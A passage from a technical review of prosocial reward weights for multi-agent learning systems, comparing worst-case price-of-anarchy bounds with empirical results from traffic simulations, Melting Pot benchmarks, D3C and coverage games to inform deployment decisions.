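Wolpert and Tumer's simulations included networks with Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer. In their example, six drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has one road that takes 10x minutes with x users and one that takes 50 + x. With three drivers on each route, every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. A new link that takes 10 + x minutes then connects the two 10x roads to form a third route. Selfish drivers end up split evenly, two per route, and every trip takes 92 minutes.

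A small altruism weight undoes this. If one driver leaves the link for an old route, its trip goes from 92 to 93 minutes, but the other five save 29 minutes in total, so it moves if α is above 1/29. The second driver on the link then loses 2 minutes by leaving and saves the others 28, so it moves if α is above 1/14, or about 0.07. At α = 0.1 both leave, and the trips take 83 minutes again.

In networks with Braess's paradox, a driver who leaves the bad state relieves a crowded road and joins roads that are much less sensitive to traffic. These networks are therefore a favourable test for prosocial rewards, as stag hunts are.

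### Agents that learn how much to share

All the rewards so far have a weight that the designer sets in advance. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) let agents adjust the weights while they learn. They designed the method to reduce the price of anarchy, so it links the theorems to the training studies unusually directly.

Each agent keeps part of its own loss and passes the rest to the other agents, then trains on what it kept plus what it received. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so the total loss stays the same. If four drivers each keep a quarter of their loss and pass a quarter to each of the others, every driver trains on the group's average loss, so α = 1. The drivers start by keeping 99% of their loss, which makes α about 0.003.

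Computing the true price of anarchy would require finding the worst equilibrium and the optimum, so Gemp and colleagues replace it with a local version. They look only at the straight line between the agents' current strategies and the ones that the next learning step would produce. The local price of anarchy is the total loss at the worst equilibrium of the game restricted to that line, divided by the lowest total loss on it. Using Roughgarden's smoothness method, they prove that for small steps it is at most, up to a small error, the largest value over all agents of

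1 + step size × max(0, relative rate at which the agent's loss is rising + a correction term)

When the correction is negligible, the bound is 1 if no agent's loss is rising and 1.01 if the worst-off agent's loss is rising by 1% per step. Agents can therefore lower the bound by changing how they share losses whenever learning increases their losses.

In a simple game, they can calculate the direction of the best change. In reinforcement learning they find it by trial and error:

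1. The agent changes its shares slightly in a random direction.
2. It trains with the new shares for a random number of steps while the others do the same.
3. It compares its average return with the return before the trial.
4. If the return fell, it moves its shares in the opposite direction, by more if the fall was larger. If the return rose, it leaves them alone.
5. It starts a new trial. An optional penalty pulls the shares back towards keeping everything.

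For some of the larger games, the researchers added a constant in step 4 so that the shares also responded to improvements. They replaced the ratio with a difference so the method could handle games with negative losses.

In a Braess network with four drivers, selfish learners settled at 80 minutes per trip, while the best arrangement takes 65. Drivers using D3C came close to 65. They also had shorter trips on average in 1,000 randomly generated networks, all built to have Braess's paradox. In a ten-player prisoner's dilemma where the loss at the selfish equilibrium is 10/9 of the optimal loss, D3C reached the optimum over 1,000 runs. It also reached the optimum when that ratio was 10.

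The larger benchmarks gave more mixed results. In Coins, either of two agents gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. Over ten runs, D3C approached the returns of a fully shared reward. In one run the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again. In Cleanup, D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of selfish agents. With a fully shared reward, two of the five agents always cleaned and earned nothing from apples, whereas D3C agents took turns. In HarvestPatch, D3C agents improved slowly.

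A low local price of anarchy does not guarantee a low global one. When learning settles, losses stop changing, so in the basic version of D3C the shares stop changing too, however bad the outcome is. In an example from Gemp and colleagues, two agents who already share everything earn 1 together if they coordinate on one pair of actions, 0.75 on another and nothing otherwise. From random starting points, 3/7 of runs end at 0.75, and D3C doesn't intervene because nobody's loss is rising. D3C helps agents who are heading into a bad state but isn't designed to get them out of one, so drivers who began at the Braess equilibrium would present the same problem.

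D3C can also produce unequal weights. In a simulated election with two parties of two candidates each, every candidate learned to give its party colleague about the same weight as itself and each opponent about a tenth of that. Gemp and colleagues wanted this outcome because the parties were rivals. In a congestion game, the same pattern of weights would be the one behind Bilò's limit of 17/3, which is higher than the limit of 3 for agents who care about everyone equally.

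### The measurements beside the bounds

The next table compares total travel time under each prosocial reward in the road studies with total travel time under the selfish reward in the same setting.

| Setting | Prosocial agents | α | Change from selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingolstadt | 40% of cars | 0.1 | −0.4% |
| Ingolstadt | 40% of cars | 0.2 | about +0.1% |
| Two routes, one with priority | 10 of 22 | no equivalent | −15% to −18% |
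| Saint-Arnoult | 10 of 111 | no equivalent | −0.02% |
| Csömör, social | 377 of 1,200 | about 0.005 | +0.1% |
| Csömör, altruistic | 377 of 1,200 | 1 | +8% |
| Braess network with D3C | all 4 | learned | about −19% |

The bounds are much larger. For linear delays, raising everyone's α from 0 to 0.1 moves the worst-case bound from 2.5 to 2.57 and the bound for the potential minimiser from 1.58 to 1.49. Delays on real roads rise more steeply in heavy traffic, which makes the bounds very large. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) calculates these bounds for Pigou's toll, which corresponds to α = 1.

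| Highest degree of the delays | No toll (α = 0) | Toll equal to delay caused (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 |

A limit of 391 is too high for any experiment in a town to contradict, and a 0.4% improvement is consistent with a limit that rises with α. The bounds also compare an outcome with the optimum, while the town studies compare it with what happened before automation or under another reward. Nobody knows the optimum for Ingolstadt, where 1,000 cars with four routes each have 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so the 0.4% saving could be most of what was available or a small part of it. Brown's index does use the selfish outcome as its baseline, and the 8% in Csömör is well below the 31% it allows for that share of altruists on series-parallel networks with linear delays.

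There is a theoretical reason to expect better outcomes in towns than in the worst case. Paccagnan and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, on a fixed network, charging drivers for the delay they cause becomes optimal as the number of drivers grows. This result doesn't cover their own worst cases, because there the network changes with the number of drivers. A town with hundreds of cars, each a small part of the traffic on a given set of roads, is closer to the fixed network than to three agents who each occupy half the network. But the result assumes that every driver responds to the toll, and in the town studies most of the drivers were human and selfish.

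The worst-case limits are poor forecasts of the size of the effect in these networks, and the direction of the average effect isn't safe to assume either. The same kind of reward helped in Ingolstadt at α = 0.1 but stopped helping at 0.2. In Csömör, the most altruistic reward did far more harm than any prosocial reward did good in a real town's network. In the two-route network, where every equilibrium is optimal in theory, selfish learners missed the optimum by about a fifth.

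Three runs per setting are also too few to reveal much about rare outcomes. If one training run in ten ended in a bad equilibrium, a set of three runs would include no such case 73% of the time. A more direct test would train fully altruistic agents in the six-resource game and start some of the runs near the bad state. This would measure how often the agents stay there, which neither the theorem nor the town simulations can do.

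## How far do benchmark averages carry over to a new system?

Prosocial rewards gave different results in different towns, so a developer can't assume that an average from someone else's experiments will hold for a new system. The developer's agents may face a different kind of game, meet partners they never trained with, and all run copies of a policy from a single training run. Worst-case bounds may also fail to apply, because they depend on assumptions about costs and behaviour that a real system may not satisfy.

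### Which games the benchmarks contain

Cooperation contests, like most training studies, use games where selfish agents do badly. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses four environments where the group gets its best result only if agents cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest for language-model agents. In most of its scenarios, an agent does well only by finding gains it can share. An average over such games is a poor guide to a system where selfish agents already do well.

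The usual definition of a social dilemma excludes the harm that the congestion bounds describe. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, require that the group's total rise whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. A fully altruistic agent (α = 1) then always prefers to cooperate, so universal cooperation is the only equilibrium when all agents are fully altruistic. In the six-resource game, the first such agent to leave the bad state doesn't improve the total, so no experiment confined to social dilemmas in this sense can contain that trap.

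Willis and colleagues also measured how much sharing different environments need. In their setup, each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, which *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines for simple games, is the largest s that still resolves the dilemma. On the common scale,

α = (1 − s)/[(n − 1)s]

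Suppose five agents each have 1 unit. Every unit they put into a common fund becomes 2 units, which all five split equally. An agent that contributes its unit loses 0.6 on net and gives the other four 1.6 in total. It therefore contributes if α is above 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, which corresponds to keeping less than 40% of its reward.

For games too complex to solve this way, Willis and colleagues first trained selfish agents, then increased the sharing in steps. They looked for the smallest amount of sharing at which the group's total was statistically no worse than the best they measured. This is a demanding test because the agents have to abandon selfish policies they have already learned.

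| Environment | Agents | Self-interest level | Altruism weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest (apples regrow unless agents strip a patch) | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.4 |
| Clean Up (apples grow only if agents clean a river) | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none | sharing slightly lowered the total |

In the mushroom game, total reward was highest when one of the five agents followed the policy that the researchers had labelled as defecting. The game had looked like a public-goods problem because red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and blue ones reward only the others. But eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does best by eating green ones, whose reward everyone shares. Specialists misjudged the incentives in this small grid world, so a developer can also misjudge them in a server network.

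The required weights don't transfer between environments either. Commons Harvest needed an α of at least 0.33, while the overall gain in the simulated Ingolstadt traffic was already gone at 0.2. In both apple games, the weight at the self-interest level gave better results than a fully shared reward, so an experiment that compares only α = 0 with α = 1 can miss the most useful setting.

Results are more mixed across a broader collection of games than in the studies that chose social dilemmas. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite of 21 games, 17 of which are not purely competitive. They trained agents with three learning methods, using either a selfish reward or a fully shared one. Averaged over the three methods, their reported training returns were higher with the shared reward in eight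 of the 17 games and lower in seven, although one of those seven differences was tiny. The other two games involved cooking, and no agents learned to play them.

Small changes to a game can reverse the effect of the shared reward. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the shared reward raised the average return from 16 to 60. In a version where the apples grow in rooms that one agent can defend, it lowered the average from 68 to 24. An agent that controls a room benefits later from the apples it leaves, so it already has a selfish reason not to pick them all.

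### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot's main purpose is to test agents with partners they didn't meet in training. Leibo and colleagues trained these partners separately, gave them particular habits, and mixed them with the agents under test. The score is the average return of the tested agents alone. The next table averages the results of the three learning methods.

| Game | Group | Selfish | Prosocial |
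|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open | 16 that trained together | 16.2 | 60.3 |
| | 14, with 2 greedy strangers | 16.1 | 21.5 |
| | 10, with 6 greedy strangers | 16.4 | 9.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 that trained together | 7.2 | 20.5 |
| | 6, with 2 defectors | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| | 1, with 7 cooperators | 26.8 | 5.7 |
| Stag hunt | 8 that trained together | 28.7 | 31.0 |
| | 1, with 7 that hunt stag | 32.7 | 18.5 |
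| | 1, with 7 that hunt hare | 25.3 | 4.2 |

Two greedy strangers among 16 agents removed most of the prosocial agents' advantage in Commons Harvest, and six reversed it. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learn only cooperative strategies when they train together, so defectors can exploit them. In Clean Up, the main exception, only the prosocial agents learned policies significantly better than random.

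A lone prosocial agent also did badly among cooperators, so exploitation doesn't explain every loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is partly a result of the scoring, because a selfish visitor can earn more by exploiting its partners. But a visitor among stag hunters does best by hunting stag too, and the prosocial agents still earned much less. The lazy agent problem may be responsible, since a fully shared reward also gives an agent credit for hunts it takes no part in.

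The score also excludes the partners' returns, which were higher on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. A company that cares only about its own agents' returns would interpret these results differently from a regulator who cares about everyone's returns.

This study trained each learning method only once per game. Its successor, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), used three runs per game and expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall. They did best in Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, some versions of Commons Harvest and, unlike in 2021, the stag hunt. The learning method that had ranked last now ranked first, which Agapiou and colleagues attribute mainly to an added component that adjusts for the scale of rewards.

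Later contests suggest that agents can score highly with strangers without treating them well. In the 2023 contest that Trivedi and colleagues describe, 8 of 23 teams beat the best earlier baseline on 51 unseen scenarios, and the winning entry used hand-written rules. But the strangers often did poorly alongside the highest-scoring agents. One video shows two agents from the same team eliminating the only stranger and then dividing the territory between themselves.

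Agents in the language-model contest had a similar problem with unfamiliar situations. The 25 teams all wrote code around the same 9-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple rational baseline. Several participants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had scored much higher on the scenarios available during development. These scores are out of date because current models are far more capable, and the contest didn't compare prosocial with selfish rewards. The drop from familiar to new scenarios is still a reason to distrust scores on the cases developers used for tuning.

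### What a few runs can rule out

If a training run ends badly with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all end well is (1 − p)^N. This chance is at least 5% for every p up to

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

N good runs therefore rule out only probabilities above this value, at 95% confidence. The right-hand column of the next table lists example studies with each number of runs, whether or not all their runs went well.

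| Runs, all good | Bad outcome may still be as likely as | Example with this many runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Leibo and colleagues |
| 3 | 63% | Agapiou and colleagues; the Ingolstadt and Csömör simulations |
| 5 | 45% | Willis and colleagues |
| 8 | 31% | Language models in Trust-and-Split |
| 10 | 26% | D3C in the Coins game |
| 100 | 3% | The weak-link game with five agents |
| 300 | 1% | The stag hunt with two agents |

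These percentages are upper limits, not estimates. Someone who started out considering every value of p equally likely would, after five good runs, estimate a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, that the sixth would be bad. That is still high for a system that many people depend on. The calculation also assumes that the new system's training starts from the same range of policies as the experiments. Even 300 good runs that started from random policies provide little evidence about agents that take over a system already stuck in a bad equilibrium.

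An average can hide runs that go badly. At an α of 0.2 in Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues report a mean total of 208 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 231. Agents earn 1 point per apple, so a standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that some runs ended near zero and others far above the average. Three runs at 39 and two at 461 would produce these figures, as would other combinations. At an α of 0.4, the mean was 540 and the standard deviation was 45, which suggests that every run reached a good outcome.

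Peysakhovich and Lerer found the same kind of split in their more complex stag hunts, where each group ended up either always playing safe or always taking the risk. Researchers could show such splits by plotting every run or by reporting the share of runs that ended in each outcome.

### Many copies of one policy

A company that trains one policy and installs it in a thousand vehicles has only one training outcome. Suppose training produces a bad policy 10% of the time, and the company operates in 100 separate cities. If it trained a new policy for each city, it would expect about 10 bad cities, with a standard deviation of 3. If it copies one policy everywhere, it has a 90% chance of no bad cities and a 10% chance of 100. The average is still about 10 bad cities, but the standard deviation is 30.

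The example assumes that the policy alone determines the outcome. Differences between cities would make the results less uniform. Agents that keep learning after deployment might also diverge, although they would all start from the same point and could easily reach the same equilibrium.

Trivedi and colleagues tested each final submission for 80 episodes per scenario, which measures that submission's behaviour quite precisely but not how a second training run with the same method would turn out. Estimating that requires repeated training. However, an average over many training runs describes the method rather than the particular policy that a company is about to install.

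Copying one agent can also make a group that worked well in training perform badly. Leibo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained group with copies of one of its members.

| Game and agents | Original group | Copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, prosocial (V-MPO method) | 188.6 | 13.5 |
| Clean Up, prosocial (A3C method) | 36.9 | 20.9 |
| Chemistry game, selfish (OPRE method) | 237.9 | 1.5 |
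| Commons Harvest, open, prosocial (V-MPO method) | 65.7 | 65.9 |

The losses occur where agents have divided the work. In the version of Clean Up that Willis and colleagues used, one agent learned to clean full time and picked no apples, relying on its share of the others' reward. Seven copies of that agent would keep the river clean but pick no apples, while seven copies of an agent that never cleans would soon run out of apples. In Commons Harvest, every agent needs the same restraint, so copying does no harm. Leibo and colleagues note that developers could include groups of identical copies in training, which would expose this problem before deployment.

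### Where the worst-case bounds fit badly

A bound covers every game in its class, but a real system may lie outside the class or far from its worst member. Several studies have estimated how much time selfish drivers waste in real cities. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, calculated equilibria on maps of the main roads in three cities, using a formula in which delay rises with the tenth power of traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) did a similar calculation for Sioux Falls, a standard test network. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used trips to school recorded by sensors that students in Singapore carried.

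| Place | Source of the figure | Actual or equilibrium time relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Calculated for one trip at the worst traffic level | 1.30 |
| New York | Calculated for one trip, highest value found | 1.28 |
| London | Calculated for one trip, highest value found | 1.24 |
| Sioux Falls | Calculated at median traffic | 1.005 |
| Singapore, all students | Recorded trips | 1.11 to 1.22 |
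| Singapore, car trips only | Recorded trips | 1.40 to 1.94 |

When each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, the worst-case ratio is 1.33 for linear delays and about 3.5 for delays that grow with the tenth power of traffic. The ratios calculated for cities are far below 3.5 and depend heavily on the amount of traffic. In Sioux Falls, the ratio is exactly 1 when traffic is light, rises at intermediate levels, and returns towards 1 when traffic is very heavy.

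The Singapore figures need more caution because Monnot and colleagues could not observe the coordinated optimum. They compared each recorded trip with the fastest trip that Google's directions offered. The upper figures use light-traffic times as the baseline, so they count as waste even congestion that no choice of routes could remove. The lower figures use heavy-traffic times. Even so, car trips took at least 1.40 times as long as the baseline, slightly more than the bound for linear delays.

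None of these studies included altruistic drivers, so they don't test how the worst case changes with α. They do indicate how much travel time a prosocial reward could save. If the ratio for selfish traffic at equilibrium is 1.005, no reward can cut total travel time by more than about 0.5%. At 1.30, better routing could cut it by at most 23%. When the possible gain is only 0.5%, a developer has little reason to accept even a small risk of a much worse equilibrium.

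Bounds can also be too low for a real system. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) notes that the ratio has no upper limit if delays grow without bound as a road approaches its capacity, for example when the delay is 1/(capacity − load). Simple models of server queues use the same formula, so a developer whose agents share servers can't rely on the figures for linear delays. Even with linear delays, the ratio has no upper limit if the delay formula can include negative constants, as Piliouras and colleagues allow.

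The equilibrium bounds assume that agents choose their actions once, but repeated play changes the set of equilibria. Over many rounds, threats of punishment can sustain cooperation in a social dilemma such as Trust-and-Split, but they can also sustain wasteful behaviour that no agent would choose in a single round. Repeated play can therefore make the worst equilibrium less relevant or worse.

Communication should help most with the traps that altruism creates. One message proposing a time to switch might be enough to free ten fully altruistic agents from an expensive shared resource, but the bounds assume that agents can't make such an agreement. Language-model agents can make such proposals, but those in the contest that Smith and colleagues ran often failed to use the opportunity. Their expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required coordination, and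 lower by similar amounts in scenarios that required persuasion or negotiation.

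## Which kind of evidence should a deployment decision rely on?

A developer deciding whether to use a prosocial reward needs to know how bad the outcome could be in their particular system and how likely that is, and neither a worst-case bound nor an average over training runs provides both. The bound rules out some outcomes as long as its assumptions hold, while the average shows what to expect if deployment resembles training.

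### The case for each, and the best reply

Worst-case guarantees need very little information. A developer may not know how other companies' agents learn, which of them its own agents will meet, or what state the system will be in at launch. A bound on equilibria covers every learning process that settles in an equilibrium, wherever it started. It also avoids an assumption that Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) consider unrealistic. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, they point out that many results about the stability of multi-agent learning assume that all the agents learn in much the same way.

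Piliouras and colleagues give the best reply. Beyond the instability of the worst equilibria, they object that a bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose ten selfish agents choose between two identical machines, each with a delay equal to its number of users. The lowest total delay is 50, so a guarantee of 2.5 times the optimum allows totals up to 125. If all ten agents choose the same machine, the total is 100, which is within the guarantee. Yet any of them could have kept its expected delay to 5.5 instead of 10 by choosing a machine with a coin toss. Piliouras and colleagues prove that such guarantees can allow states in which every agent does far worse than it could have ensured by itself.

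Bounds also depend on assumptions about costs, and ordinary systems can violate them. Piliouras and colleagues describe a machine that needs 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it has to reset in between. They model its delay with x tasks as 2x − 1, which the bound doesn't cover because the constant is negative. In one of their two-agent games with negative constants, each agent's cost is 1 in one equilibrium and w in the other, where w can be any number above 1. A developer who fits a delay curve to server logs could get a negative constant and not notice that the bound no longer applies.

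Evidence about learning dynamics shows how likely different outcomes are, which a worst-case bound does not. Piliouras and colleagues want theorists to concentrate on the behaviour that learners reach from a substantial share of starting points. But this evidence applies only to the learning rules and starting points studied, and a single run may reveal little. In one of their examples, six agents with two actions each learn well enough that, on average, none could have gained by consistently replacing one action with the other. Even so, their play never settles if they start in exactly matched pairs. If the pairs differ very slightly, the agents end up in one of several quite different cycles, depending on exactly how the pairs differ.

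The argument from instability is also weaker for prosocial agents than for selfish ones, because altruism often makes an agent prefer to stay where a selfish agent would be indifferent. The ten fully altruistic agents settled on sharing an expensive resource from 44% of the starting beliefs, so a developer can't dismiss that equilibrium as purely theoretical.

### Three decision rules

The combined stag hunt and cost-sharing game makes the disagreement concrete. Its lowest possible total cost is 7.

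| Reward | Average total | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0) | 11.5 | 13 |
| Prosocial (α = 1) | 10.05 | 21 |

The expected-cost rule is to choose the option with the lowest total cost after weighting each outcome's cost by its probability. By this measure, the prosocial reward is better by 1.45. The rule is reasonable for someone who will face the same choice many times and trusts the assumed starting beliefs, which here are uniform.

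The minimax rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, and it favours the selfish reward, whose worst equilibrium costs 13, against 21 for the prosocial reward. However, it ignores average outcomes. If the expensive resource cost 2.1 instead of 9, the prosocial reward would have a worst equilibrium of 14.1 and an average of about 9.6. Minimax would still favour the selfish reward, even though its average cost would be 1.9 higher and its worst case only 1.1 lower.

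A compromise is to score each option as

(1 − w) × average + w × worst equilibrium

where w is the weight on the worst equilibrium. The two rewards score the same when

(1 − w) × 1.45 = w × 8

which gives w = 1.45/9.45, or about 15%. Above that weight, the selfish reward wins. One way to choose w is to ask how likely it is that the assumptions behind the average will fail in the most damaging way. The break-even weight depends heavily on how bad the trap is.

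| Cost of the expensive resource | Average saving from α = 1 | Increase in the worst equilibrium | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 9 | 1.45 | 8 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.27 | 99 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 999,999 | about 1 in 800,000 |

The average saving is nearly the same in the last two rows, so a developer who saw only averages would have no reason to treat those two systems differently.

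A more specific worry can replace the general weight. Suppose there is a probability r that the agents take over a system in which everyone already uses the expensive resource, at its original cost of 9. Fully altruistic agents then average 17.25 and selfish ones 11.5. Otherwise the starting beliefs are uniform, as before. The prosocial reward has the lower expected cost only if

(1 − r) × 10.05 + r × 17.25 < 11.5

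which requires r to be below about 20%. This calculation uses nothing but expected cost, and it still reverses the choice. Some of the disagreement over prosocial rewards may therefore be a disagreement about starting points, which a developer can investigate.

### A weight between 0 and 1

The rules conflict partly because the developer had only two options. If both agents use the expensive resource and one leaves, that agent gains 3.5 and the other loses 4.5. At α = 1 the agent stays, but at α = 0.75 it counts the other's loss as only 3.375, so it leaves. The lower weight still makes agents much more willing to hunt than selfish agents are.

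| α | Average total | Worst equilibrium | Limit on the cost of the sharing part at any price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 9.57 | 13 | 8 |
| 1 | 10.05 | 21 | none |

A weight of 0.75 gives a lower average than full altruism and the same worst equilibrium as selfishness, so none of the three rules favours either of the original options over it. (Counting equilibria in which agents randomise would raise the worst case to about 16 at both intermediate weights, but the learners in this model reach those only from starting points exactly at a threshold.)

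Setting α to exactly 0.75 would still be risky. An agent that leaves the high-cost resource lowers its perceived cost by only 0.125, which a noisy learner could easily miss. At α = 0.5 the reduction is ten times as large, and the average is only slightly higher.

The theorem helps with the last column. A developer who doesn't know the price of the expensive resource can't compute the equilibria, but the bound of n/(1 − α) still applies. With two agents and α = 0.5, no equilibrium of the sharing part can cost more than 4 times the optimum. The developer can use the bound to choose how much altruism to risk, and the average to check that the chosen weight still does some good.

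### What shifts the balance

The choice depends mostly on how well the developer knows the game. If ten agents have three options each, a computer can quickly test every single-agent move from all 59,049 joint states. The developer can then list the game's actual equilibria and does not need a bound for the whole class of games. If only the general form of the costs is known, the bound may be the best guarantee available. If even that form is uncertain, the bound has no basis, and observed behaviour is the only evidence left.

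Evidence from training is more relevant when the deployer controls the learning rule and the starting state. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can choose the starting state as well as the reward. In the combined game, it could put both fully altruistic agents on the cheap resource at launch, which would lower their average from 10.05 to 9.25. If it could also start the agents hunting together, even selfish agents would stay at the optimum, so it would not need a prosocial reward.

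On open infrastructure, the developer controls neither the partners its agents meet nor the starting conditions. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* recommends assuming that agents connecting to anonymous counterparts might face attack, manipulation or incompatibility. This is a reason to consider the worst case, but the price of anarchy is the wrong measure of it here, because it assumes that every agent is trying to lower its own perceived cost, and an attacker may accept a higher cost to cause harm. A more suitable measure is the highest cost that any behaviour by the partners could impose on the developer's agents.

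Controlling a larger share of the agents can make outcomes better or worse. Hammond and colleagues warn that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to prevent conflict when self-interested companies build the agents independently. On Brown's road networks, the possible harm peaks when half the traffic is altruistic. In the combined game, a mixed pair is safer than a fully altruistic one, because the selfish agent always leaves the expensive resource and its partner follows. The mixed pair's worst equilibrium is 13, and its average lies between 9.25 and 11.5, depending on which agent adapts first when one hunts and the other forages. Evidence from an all-prosocial population can therefore make a mixed one look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

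The worst case matters less if it can be reversed, provided that somebody notices the problem. Suppose two fully altruistic agents always start on the worse of two resources, and an operator moves them both to the better one after a fraction f of the operating time. Their average total is 9.25 + 8f, where lower is better, so they still do better than selfish agents, whose total is 11.5, if f is less than 28%. But the operator can't detect the problem from the agents' own rewards, since neither agent can do better by switching alone. The operator has to compare the total with an estimate of what is possible, or try moving both agents at once.

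Some failures happen too fast for people to correct as they happen. In the 2010 flash crash, which Hammond and colleagues discuss, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Markets now use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move sharply, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that infrastructure for undoing agents' actions could help elsewhere. Where no such safeguard exists and the damage is permanent, a developer has good reason to give more weight to the worst equilibrium.

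An average is a better guide to many independent deployments than to one. Switching a pair in the combined game from α = 0 to α = 1, with the same starting beliefs, lowers the total in about 34% of cases, raises it in 10%, and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Over many independent pairs the gains outweigh the losses, but copies of a single training run would all gain or lose together.

### The measure also changes the best reward

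Engineers who design rewards for teams of machines face the same choice before there is a reward to accept or reject, because the reward that best protects against a bad equilibrium is usually not the one that makes the best equilibrium good. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) worked out this trade-off exactly for coverage games in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*.

In a coverage game, each agent picks a resource to cover, as a drone might pick a stretch of a wildfire's edge to watch. Each resource has a value, and the group's welfare is the total value of the resources that at least one agent covers. When j agents cover a resource of value v, each receives v × f(j). The designer chooses f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on without knowing the resources or the agents' options. Guarantees are expressed as shares of the best possible welfare, so higher is better.

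Two rules mark the ends of the range:

- The **marginal contribution rule** pays the full value to an agent that covers a resource alone and nothing to agents that share one. This is a difference reward, like the one Wolpert and Tumer proposed for routers, so it is the counterpart of α = 1.
- **Gairing's rule**, named after Martin Gairing, pays 1, 0.418, 0.254, 0.180 and so on as the number of agents on the resource rises. Agents still receive something for duplicating each other's work.

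A small example shows why rewarding an agent for covering an already covered resource can help. Resources A and B are each worth 1. Agent 1 can cover either, while agent 2 can cover A or a worthless resource. Suppose agent 1 is on A and agent 2 is on the worthless resource. Under the marginal contribution rule, agent 2 would receive nothing for joining A, so both agents may stay where they are, with half the possible welfare. Under Gairing's rule, agent 2 would receive 0.418 for joining A, so it does. Agent 1's reward on A then falls to 0.418, so it moves to B, where it receives 1, and the group reaches the optimum.

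The same reward can lead agents away from a good outcome. Suppose agent 1 can only cover A, which is worth 1, and agent 2 can cover either A or a resource worth 0.4. Under Gairing's rule, agent 2 earns 0.418 by joining agent 1 on A, so it chooses A. Welfare is then 1 instead of 1.4, and the optimum is not an equilibrium.

| Design | Guarantee for the worst equilibrium | Guarantee for the best equilibrium |
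|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution rule | 50% | 100% |
| A rule between the two | 60% | 75% |
| Gairing's rule | 63% | 63% |

The exact figure in the last row is 1 − 1/e. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that a rule cannot beat this frontier if its payments never rise with crowding. Raising the worst-case guarantee from 50% to 60% therefore means giving up a quarter of the best-case guarantee. A designer would choose the prosocial rule if they trusted the agents to find the best equilibrium, and Gairing's rule if they feared the agents would settle in the worst one.

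Giving agents more information removes the trade-off between the guarantees for the worst and best equilibria. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent learn the value of the best uncovered resource among its own options and those of agents connected to it through their choices. If the agent's own best uncovered option is at least as valuable as any other in that group, it uses the marginal contribution rule. Otherwise, it uses Gairing's rule. The guarantees become 63% for the worst equilibrium and 100% for the best. As with the choice of α, the trade-off was partly a result of designing without knowing the system.

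How long the agents will run also affects the choice. In *Balancing Asymptotic and Transient Efficiency Guarantees in Set Covering Games*, Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2021) study agents that start with nothing covered and take turns choosing their best response. After one round, the marginal contribution rule guarantees 50% of the best possible welfare, and no rule can guarantee more after any fixed number of rounds.

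Gairing's rule does much worse at first. Konda and colleagues' formula gives a one-round guarantee of only about 30% with ten agents. The guarantee falls slowly towards zero as the number of agents grows, and is still about 16% with a thousand. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) shows that early and long-run guarantees also conflict in a broader class of games.

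Konda and colleagues also simulated 200 random games with ten agents. The marginal contribution rule was ahead on average after one round, but with more rounds Gairing's rule caught up and finished slightly ahead. These differences match the guarantees in direction but are much smaller. For a system whose tasks change every few minutes, the early guarantee is probably the relevant one, because the agents may never reach an equilibrium.

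### A test that joins the two measures

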